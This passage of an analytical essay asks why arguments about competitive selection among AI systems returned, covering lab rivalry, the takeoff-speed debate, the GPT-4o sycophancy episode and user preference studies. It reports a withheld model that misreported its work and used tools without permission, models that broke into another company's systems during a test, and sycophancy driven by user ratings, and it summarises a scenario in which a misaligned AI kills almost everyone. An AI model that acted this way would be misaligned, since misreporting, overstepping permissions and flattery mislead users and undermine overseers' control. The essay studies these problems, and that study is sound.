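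This partly answers Cowen. In the model, buyers select machines only for profit, and selection still goes wrong because they cannot fully see what they are buying. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that machines build their own successors with almost perfect heredity and that people can correct them only through prices, with no engineers to inspect and retrain each generation. Cowen also noted in Marginal Revolution that it assumes constant returns to scale. If costs rose as machines multiplied, reproduction would slow.

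### How many laboratories stand at the front

In the model and in most of his story, Hendrycks does not say how many companies develop the AI. The argument may still have become plausible because there were several laboratories at the frontier, so the number needs checking.

By late 2026 three companies had models that were very close in capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the group's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third behind those two in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

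The leading laboratories had been close for at least a year. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the Epoch index, with a margin of error from about 151.5 to 158.4. Three weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored between 152 and 153, which is statistically indistinguishable from Gemini's score.

More companies count as being at the front if the definition includes those a few months behind. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. It also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

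The leading developers of late 2022 are harder to count, because companies had not yet released some of the strongest models. But OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepMind had all trained large language models by then. DeepMind was separate from Google's own AI group until the two merged in 2023. On this rough count, the number of leading developers has not grown, so an increase cannot explain why selection arguments returned.

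Rivalry among the laboratories may have become fiercer, but most of the commercial race set off by ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 came after Hendrycks had started researching his paper. Its bibliography shows that he was looking up sources on 12 and 13 December. The paper mentions ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have encouraged him. Technical progress accelerated later still. Epoch AI dates a near doubling in the growth of the best index score to April 2024.

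The argument depends on there being more than one developer. The paper opens with a happy story about a fictional laboratory, OpenMind, that discovers how to build human-level AI, sells it cheaply enough to discourage imitators, and dominates the market as Google dominates search. Its well-meaning researchers then shape nearly all advanced AI as they see fit. Without competing developers, the argument would lead to roughly this outcome. However, there were already several laboratories before 2022.

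Three companies are also a very small population. In population genetics, chance tends to outweigh any advantage smaller than roughly one divided by the population size, which is about a third for three companies. The comparison is loose because companies, unlike molecules, can plan, but it suggests that one good product or one bad decision could matter more than any steady selection pressure. The thousands of customised agents that businesses build on these companies' models give selection a larger population to act on. Selection also takes time. The earlier example, with a 5% advantage, took 95 rounds, which would be almost eight years even with a new generation of models every month.

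### Whether rivalry weakens safety

Rivalry between laboratories counts as selection against safety only if it changes which models people copy and use, and the less safe models gain. In the Price equation, the covariance between a model's safety and its growth must be negative.

In much of what people call a race to the bottom, companies survive but relax their rules because a competitor has released something first. This change in behaviour belongs in the equation's transmission term. But the fear of losing customers motivates it, so safety can decline across the industry without any careful company failing.

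In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, the clause makes one company's safeguards depend partly on those of its least careful competitor, and Hendrycks's argument relies on that dependence.

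Disclosure has also declined. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their training data, testing and known failures, fell from 58 to 40 between two recent editions. Competition may be the cause, because companies don't want to help their rivals, but fear of lawsuits would also make them disclose less.

The release of GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave the model the highest cybersecurity risk rating the company had ever assigned, which requires stronger safeguards before release. Two days later, OpenAI announced the launch in its *Safety overview* (2026). Tests had already been going on for weeks, so the two days between announcements are little evidence of how much safety work OpenAI did. The timing does look rushed, however, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased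 rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described a company trying to regain the initiative.

OpenAI also limited the first phase to businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities. Semafor compared this to Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model. According to MacRumors (2026), Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected companies because the model could exploit security flaws as well as find them. Companies watch each other's precautions as well as their shortcuts, and OpenAI may have copied this precaution from Anthropic.

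The clearest evidence against the argument came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had been releasing models at "breakneck speed", as Gangwar (2026) put it in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, and had planned to launch this one in October.

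GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided not to release the model, although it faced close competition.

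This is also selection, but humans do the choosing, as in a breeder scenario. OpenAI faced much the same dilemma as the developer that Redwood Research imagined. It turned to making its next models safer, and within two months GPT-6.2 Astra had caught up with the best of its competitors. If giving up a model sets a company back a few weeks, selection against careful companies is weak, much as Christiano argued against Critch.

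OpenAI's decision to scrap the release supports only limited conclusions. Zeff called it rare for a major developer to drop a release over safety, and the decision followed a summer of bad publicity. In July OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and MacRumors reported similar incidents with models from Anthropic and Meta. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that earlier in September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. A joint appeal makes most sense if each company thinks that slowing down alone would put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI's tests also caught large faults, whereas the faults that buyers miss in Ely and Szentes's model are small.

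GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work and used tools without asking. Customers don't want an agent that does this, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back. A fault that customers liked would be a stronger test of whether competition favours unsafe models.

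## The debate over how fast AI will take off

Rivalry between laboratories matters to a selection argument only while no laboratory has won outright. For years, many writers on AI risk expected one project to win after a fast takeoff. If doubts about this forecast brought selection arguments back, the doubts should have grown before the arguments returned, and the arguments should have lost ground when the doubts faded.

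### From slow progress to lasting competition

Selection has time to work only if AI improves gradually. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander explained how speed affects competition. If AI improves gradually, ordinary political and economic competition will matter more than any single actor, apart from a few giants such as the US and Chinese governments. If AI improves suddenly, the team with the first transformative system will have complete control.

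A slow takeoff does not guarantee lasting competition, however. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worked out what else matters in a draft for a fellowship at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. In their simplest model, the first AI to become powerful attacks its rival as soon as it can, and the rival tries to get its defences up in time. Let T be the time that either AI needs to become powerful, A the time to prepare an attack, D the time to prepare a defence, and L the rival's lag. The attack comes at T + A and the defence at L + T + D, so a single AI wins if

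A < L + D

The length of the takeoff, T, appears on both sides and cancels, so it makes no difference by itself. In the model, if an attack takes about 30 days, a defence takes 3 days and the lag is 15 days, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6 days, a single winner is almost certain.

Speed still matters indirectly, because the same lag gives the leader a bigger advantage when progress is fast. A project that is three months ahead is 19% more capable than its nearest rival if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. In the second case, the leader probably needs much less time to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that sudden jumps in capability could lengthen the lag, while more projects would shorten it.

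Competition can also end later. One company might buy or outgrow the rest, or governments might agree to limit what their AIs can do. A selection argument therefore holds only if the survivors stay independent and keep competing over something that affects which systems people copy.

The time available for selection is also better measured in rounds of copying than in years, because selection acts once per round. AI that helps to design its successors would shorten the rounds. The 95 rounds in the earlier example would take 95 years with annual generations, but less than two years with weekly ones. Christiano made a similar point in December 2021, when he told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that a short period for humans could contain many generations of change for AIs. If several AIs survived a fast takeoff, selection might even be stronger, because people would have less time in each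 generation to find bad traits and train them out.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

The dispute goes back to 2008, when Hanson, who had already written about selection among uploads, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, as industrialisation did, while Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years.

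Christiano took over the gradualist side in a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*, a year before his story about influence-seeking patterns. He predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Annual growth would therefore rise from 3% to around 19% for several years before it reached 100%. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

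In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the post, and he and Christiano then argued about it in an online chat, which MIRI published with other discussions from that autumn. Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that can already transform the economy. Yudkowsky replied that a small technical difference can make an enormous practical one. For example, chimpanzees have most of what is in a human brain but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world, and a nuclear pile in which each neutron leads to 1.001 new ones behaves very differently from one in which it leads to 0.999. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful and will find the easy improvements early.

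Christiano expected smooth progress partly because many people would be spending heavily on AI, leaving few easy gains for one laboratory to discover alone. This competition helps make progress gradual, which in turn leaves room for competitors. Anyone who already expected a crowded field therefore had a reason to doubt a fast takeoff, so the doubt is hard to treat as a separate cause of the revival of selection arguments.

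The two men differed most about the years just before AI overtakes people. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and eventually much faster programming. He expected yearly spending on AI research to grow from about $10 billion to something like trillions. Yudkowsky called that "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and he expected the world economy to stay on trend until the world abruptly ended. Christiano told Filan that one to five years would probably pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say a month.

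Coding has gone much as Christiano expected. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later its successor could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that the figure was twelve hours. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Spending has also moved closer to what Christiano expected. The largest American technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, though most of that pays for chips and buildings rather than research.

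Other results were harder to count for either side. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games. Yudkowsky thought its reported results, if true, flatly refuted Christiano's view of current AI. They later bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky thinking an early win a little more likely than Christiano did. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, but Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed too little for this to be much evidence about takeoff.

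None of this rules out a sudden end, because Yudkowsky's view also allows smooth progress until the last moment. But AI became a large business before any such end, with several companies selling capable systems, so a lone project that surprises everyone is less likely than it seemed in 2008.

The debate moved its audience towards expecting a fast takeoff. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of Christiano's four-year doubling fell by about four points, to 69%. In a simple survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer rose from 5 to 7. These people had chosen to follow one online argument, so they may not represent the field. Still, their shift came shortly before Hendrycks's paper appeared.

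### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent scenario of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in April 2025. Filan (2026) interviewed Eli Lifland, one of its authors, in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP. In the scenario, AIs come close to automating programming in early 2027, and China steals the leading American company's model. AI then improves itself from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year, meaning it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. China stays a few months behind.

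*AI 2027* has two endings. In the one its authors considered more likely, the United States and China each hand control to their AIs for fear that the other will do so first. In 2028 the two governments agree to merge their AIs into a system that is supposed to serve both countries' goals. But both AIs are misaligned, and in 2030 the merged system kills almost everyone.

Part of the apparent return to fast takeoff may be a change in what people call fast. A one-year takeoff is at the short end of the one to five years that Christiano, the gradualist, gave Filan in 2021. The two estimates have slightly different starting points, because automating programming is a narrower achievement than doubling human productivity.

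The group's later forecasts are mostly about when takeoff will start, which is a separate question from how fast it will be. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. In August 2026, Kokotajlo argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#253*) that superintelligence was probably only a few years away.

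Anthropic's report contains more direct evidence about speed. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months previously. Growth in Epoch AI's index has sped up too. Anthropic thinks AI will probably go on automating research while humans choose the direction of that research. It also considers a stall, which it thinks unlikely, and a future in which AI designs its own successors. In that future, a self-improving model could come to dominate the economy, and rare faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next.

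As long as humans direct AI research, they also limit its speed. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the slow parts of a process limit how fast the whole can run. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the process would run only five times faster. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Not all experts were coming to expect a fast takeoff. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think that human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended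 ones. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in the same month that *AI 2027* came out.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people and firms will be choosing among AI systems for a long time, so selection will have plenty of time to act. But the institutions that slow adoption can also refuse harmful products, which makes a breeder scenario more likely too. Kapoor and colleagues do not make a selection argument themselves. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

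### A slow takeoff without a race

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's sequel to *AI 2027*, describes how competition could fade without a single winner. Also called Plan A, it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted its call for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to advance slowly and safely.

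Alexander described the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. Existing companies would keep training and selling AI, but below a capability ceiling that both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they would hold the ceiling at about the level of the greatest human geniuses while those AIs worked on alignment under guard.

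Plan A would have a slow takeoff and many developers but little of the race that worried Hendrycks, because no company could get ahead by building an AI more powerful than the ceiling allowed. Companies would still compete for customers, so selection could favour whatever traits customers like. AIs from different companies and countries would also monitor one another, much as in Hendrycks's proposed Leviathan.

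The agreement might not last. Alexander noted that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, and the fear of a similar collapse is one reason the plan does not go more slowly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that researchers would discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Anthropic, which also favours having the option of a verified pause, warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. If the agreement collapsed, the race would resume, and so would selection for capability.

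### Speed and the number of AIs

The timing fits the early part of the revival, since Christiano argued for gradual progress a year before his selection story, which relies on it. But Hanson had argued for gradual progress in 2008 without comparable effect, so doubt about a fast takeoff was not enough to bring selection arguments back.

Doubts about fast takeoff explain the interest in selection arguments less well after 2022. In 2025 and 2026 some of the most prominent forecasters were predicting a takeoff of about a year, and Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. Over the same period Harris, Müller and colleagues, and Pilgrim and colleagues all published new work on selection. Widespread belief in slow takeoff is therefore probably not necessary for selection arguments to stay in circulation. But a few famous forecasts do not show what the whole field believed,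 and doubts about fast takeoff may have drawn attention to selection arguments in 2019 that later continued without those doubts.

One could reply that the number of AIs mattered all along, rather than the speed of takeoff. Recent fast scenarios have more than one AI. *AI 2027* has an American and a Chinese one, and even the fastest of Critch's 2021 stories has many competitors. On this view, selection arguments could survive a return to fast forecasts because researchers had stopped expecting a singleton to form early. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model supports the distinction, since the lag between projects affects its result but the length of the takeoff cancels out. But this reply explains the revival by a belief that several projects will stay close together, instead of by doubt about speed. That belief could also have arisen before the revival, since the field already had several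 leading laboratories.

*AI 2027* is a weak example of selection. It has only two main lines of AI, which merge soon after they become superintelligent. Competition pushes the two governments to give up control, but it does little to favour one kind of AI over another. The AIs are dangerous because they have the wrong goals and can plan, so the story doesn't depend on any claim about which systems get copied.

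## The GPT-4o sycophancy episode and selection by users

The speed of takeoff affects how long selection could last, but not which traits would spread. One trait that might spread is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. Sycophancy is a harder test of whether commercial pressure removes harmful traits, because many customers like it.

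### Four days in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately began complaining about flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes one user who, as a joke, proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal. The chatbot thought the plan was promising. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

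OpenAI published that account on 2 May. In a shorter one a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The May account explained how the feedback entered training. OpenAI's models write answers to a prompt, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

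A made-up example shows how a small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. Training favours the honest answer until the ratings make up more than a third of the total weight, and then it favours the flattering one.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called the launch the wrong decision. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version,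 which took about a day. It promised to block future launches over problems with honesty or personality, even when A/B tests looked good.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's engineers had made many slightly different versions of the update. Tests of intelligence and safety narrowed these to a handful, which went to users for A/B testing. A version that employees called HH did best. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and prolong conversations, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures.

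The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

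In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users revolted again, partly over the newer model's colder personality. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026) and most people use ChatGPT without paying.

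GPT-4o came close to the charming chatbot that Hendrycks had imagined in 2023. It did not have to want to survive for its users' outrage to keep it available about six months longer, or for some of its character to carry over to later models. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### How preferences reach the next model

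Users' preferences can affect AI systems in three ways: companies train models on ratings, companies choose between versions by testing them on users, and customers switch products. Only the last two are selection among systems.

Training on ratings strengthens some patterns within a single model, but it starts with one model and ends with one. In the Price equation, the covariance between a trait and growth is zero when there is only one parent, so the whole shift towards flattery belongs in the transmission term. ChatGPT collected such ratings by asking users to pick between two answers millions of times a day, the Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained heavily on such choices improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, so users probably liked them for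 something other than greater ability.

Choosing between versions can meet all three conditions for selection. The candidates for the April update differed, and one of them went from a small test group to hundreds of millions of people while the others were not released. Inheritance is doubtful, because the released version, HH, lasted only a few days, and a version has descendants only if engineers build the next one from its parameters or reuse its recipe. This is a breeder scenario, since people decide which version to copy. But if they choose whichever version users come back to, the users make much of the decision. In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and by April 2025 the rate at which they returned had become an important measure of success.

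The products that customers switch between vary, the popular ones earn money for successors, and each company carries its methods over from one model to the next. Customers do switch, but the known cases have little to do with flattery. Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October after Google released an image generator, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses.

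The fear of losing customers may matter more than actual losses. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such pressure can change how a company trains its models and which versions it releases, even if no competitor ever wins by flattering people.

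### Whether people prefer flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 participants imagined being part of a quarrel and read an AI's verdict on it. In the other, 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. Those answers also made them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

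In the live experiment, however, Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Participants may have been reacting to criticism as much as rewarding flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels and in random order, and then pick one to continue with. Participants picked the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often praised its objective advice.

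Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. By the end, those who talked to the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This harm was small, but the sycophantic AI's users also liked the product more than the neutral AI's users did.

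A company might still gain nothing by making its chatbot more sycophantic than it already is. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One version was objective, one had the default personality, and two were sycophantic, one more strongly than the other. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the default. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default on satisfaction, respect or trust. Users might therefore select against an objective model without selecting for more sycophancy than the default already has.

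The study had about 50 people per personality, though, so it could easily have missed a small advantage, and small advantages can add up over many rounds of selection. The instructions also changed both the chatbot's tone and how often it agreed, so Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the objective version because of its tone or because of how often it agreed.

All three papers relied on what people said they felt, intended or preferred after controlled conversations. The A/B test of HH measured whether people came back, which is a closer analogue of reproductive success. But OpenAI has not published the figures, so outsiders can't tell how large HH's advantage was.

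### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models on an audience's approval. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty people with different biographies, all simulated by GPT-4o mini, each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages the majority chose and, in the more successful of their two methods, also on the audience's comments.

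Training made the models more persuasive. The trained Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's in about 56% of contests, and real people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, also 56%. The table gives the share of messages in which another AI model detected each problem before and after training with comments. The last column gives the average relative change across both models and both methods when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience that had only demographic profiles.

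| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Second audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +18% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +19% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | −6% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +9% |

The largest of these changes is the 188.6% increase in disinformation reported in the abstract. The figure is correct, but the starting rate was below 2%, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The increases in populism and misrepresentation are firmer results and occurred with both audiences, although El and Zou's choice to count populism as misalignment is debatable. The models were instructed to stay truthful, so false claims increased despite an explicit safeguard.

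The competition in El and Zou's training was between two messages from the same model, although they describe the models themselves as competing. Their experiment is therefore a case of training on ratings, like the April update, rather than selection among systems, but it does suggest what such selection would favour. If buyers repeatedly compared two sellers' pitches and the winner's type got the next copy, a type with a 56% win rate would grow from 1% of the market to half in about 40 rounds. Yet if the trained Llama completely replaced the untrained one, misrepresentation would rise only from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. Selection would do serious damage only if the training were repeated and the effect grew each time, which El and Zou did not test.

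### Public rankings

Rankings let users' votes influence which versions companies release. On Chatbot Arena, a website that started in 2023, anyone can enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The votes produce a public score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, but they checked their complaint with their own submissions.

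The same model, entered twice under different names, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more. If that is a 95% margin, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points above the average by luck alone. Luck isn't heritable, so part of what a company gains by picking the top scorer won't carry over to the next model.

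Developers can train models to please these voters, so the ability can carry over to later models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test that resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. They did not measure flattery, but their results show that a ranking can reward a skill specific to its voters. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment suggests that agreeing with people could be part of that skill.

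### Correction and the demand for accuracy

OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update is a good argument against the claim that selection favours sycophancy. The company overruled its own A/B test within days, partly because users complained. People evidently dislike obvious flattery, and developers can remove a trait that their tests had favoured.

But the correction was partial, since OpenAI went back only to GG, which remained the default while evidence of harm accumulated. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. It is unclear from this count how many of the crises the chatbot caused or how many involved GG. But the cases help explain why the company had reasons besides customer demand to change course, including five lawsuits over deaths.

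According to Platformer, the fix reduced engagement, and OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to raise it again without bringing the sycophancy back. In Ely and Szentes's model, only faults too small for buyers to notice survive. HH's flattery was blatant enough to become a joke, but a slightly too agreeable chatbot would produce few complaints and might keep its users.

Buyers also reward accuracy, and companies advertise it. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.5 Instant, its new default model in May 2026, by claiming it made 52.5% fewer false statements than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions in areas like medicine and law, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Anthropic's success with programmers also suggests that buyers reward accuracy, since it is hard to use flattery to get anyone to accept code that doesn't run.

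However, a model can do as well as others on knowledge tests and still be more likely to accept a user's wrong answer. In Naveed and Fain's tests, all four personalities scored between 53% and 54% on neutral general-knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to a different set of questions, the objective version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most sycophantic 9%. A buyer who compared only the general-knowledge scores would see almost no difference, so demand for accuracy restrains sycophancy only where people can check the answers. They can check a program by running it, but they have no similar way to test advice about a quarrel with a friend.

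It is unclear whether sycophancy has risen or fallen since 2025. GPT-5 was probably an improvement. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. OpenAI then made its successors warmer, which may or may not have made them agree with users more. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini in its default form agreed with users' stated opinions between 72% and 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When given 1,591 conflicts told from both sides, it assured both parties that they were not at fault in a quarter of them. These rates are high, but they come from one small model at one time. Establishing a trend would require running the same tests on successive default models.

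### Evidence that arrived after the argument

The GPT-4o episode could not have caused Hendrycks's paper, which appeared two years earlier, and the experiments came even later than the episode. Mass deployment in general is a slightly more plausible cause, because ChatGPT was about four months old when the paper came out. But Hendrycks's main story, about companies that hand work to AI agents, does not depend on the public using chatbots.

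Researchers had also recognised sycophancy before it became a public scandal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the warning about "sycophant models" to a researcher in 2021 and report that Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. At that point it was mainly a problem of training a single model on human approval, and researchers could recognise it without a theory of competing populations.

The argument may have influenced the evidence, rather than the reverse. El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* takes its name from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay on Moloch and uses that essay's argument about competition to frame a new experiment. The GPT-4o episode could still have helped keep selection arguments in circulation after April 2025, since it gave writers a real product to cite instead of imaginary firms and uploads.

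## Business adoption data and selection among firms

Customers select among AI products when they switch chatbots, and selection might also act on the businesses that buy those products. In Critch's production web scenario, nearly every firm automates because the holdouts fall behind. Something similar would be under way now if companies that rely heavily on AI were taking business from companies that don't. Rising adoption alone does not show this, because firms may copy one another or buy the same software in the same year without any of them shrinking or closing.

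### Splitting an average into its parts

Productivity economists have a standard way to separate these possibilities, and it also works for AI reliance. Let r be the proportion of a firm's work that AI does and s its market share. The industry's average reliance, R, is the sum of s·r over all firms. If r′ and s′ are the values one period later, the change in R is the sum of four parts.

| Part | Which firms | What each firm adds |
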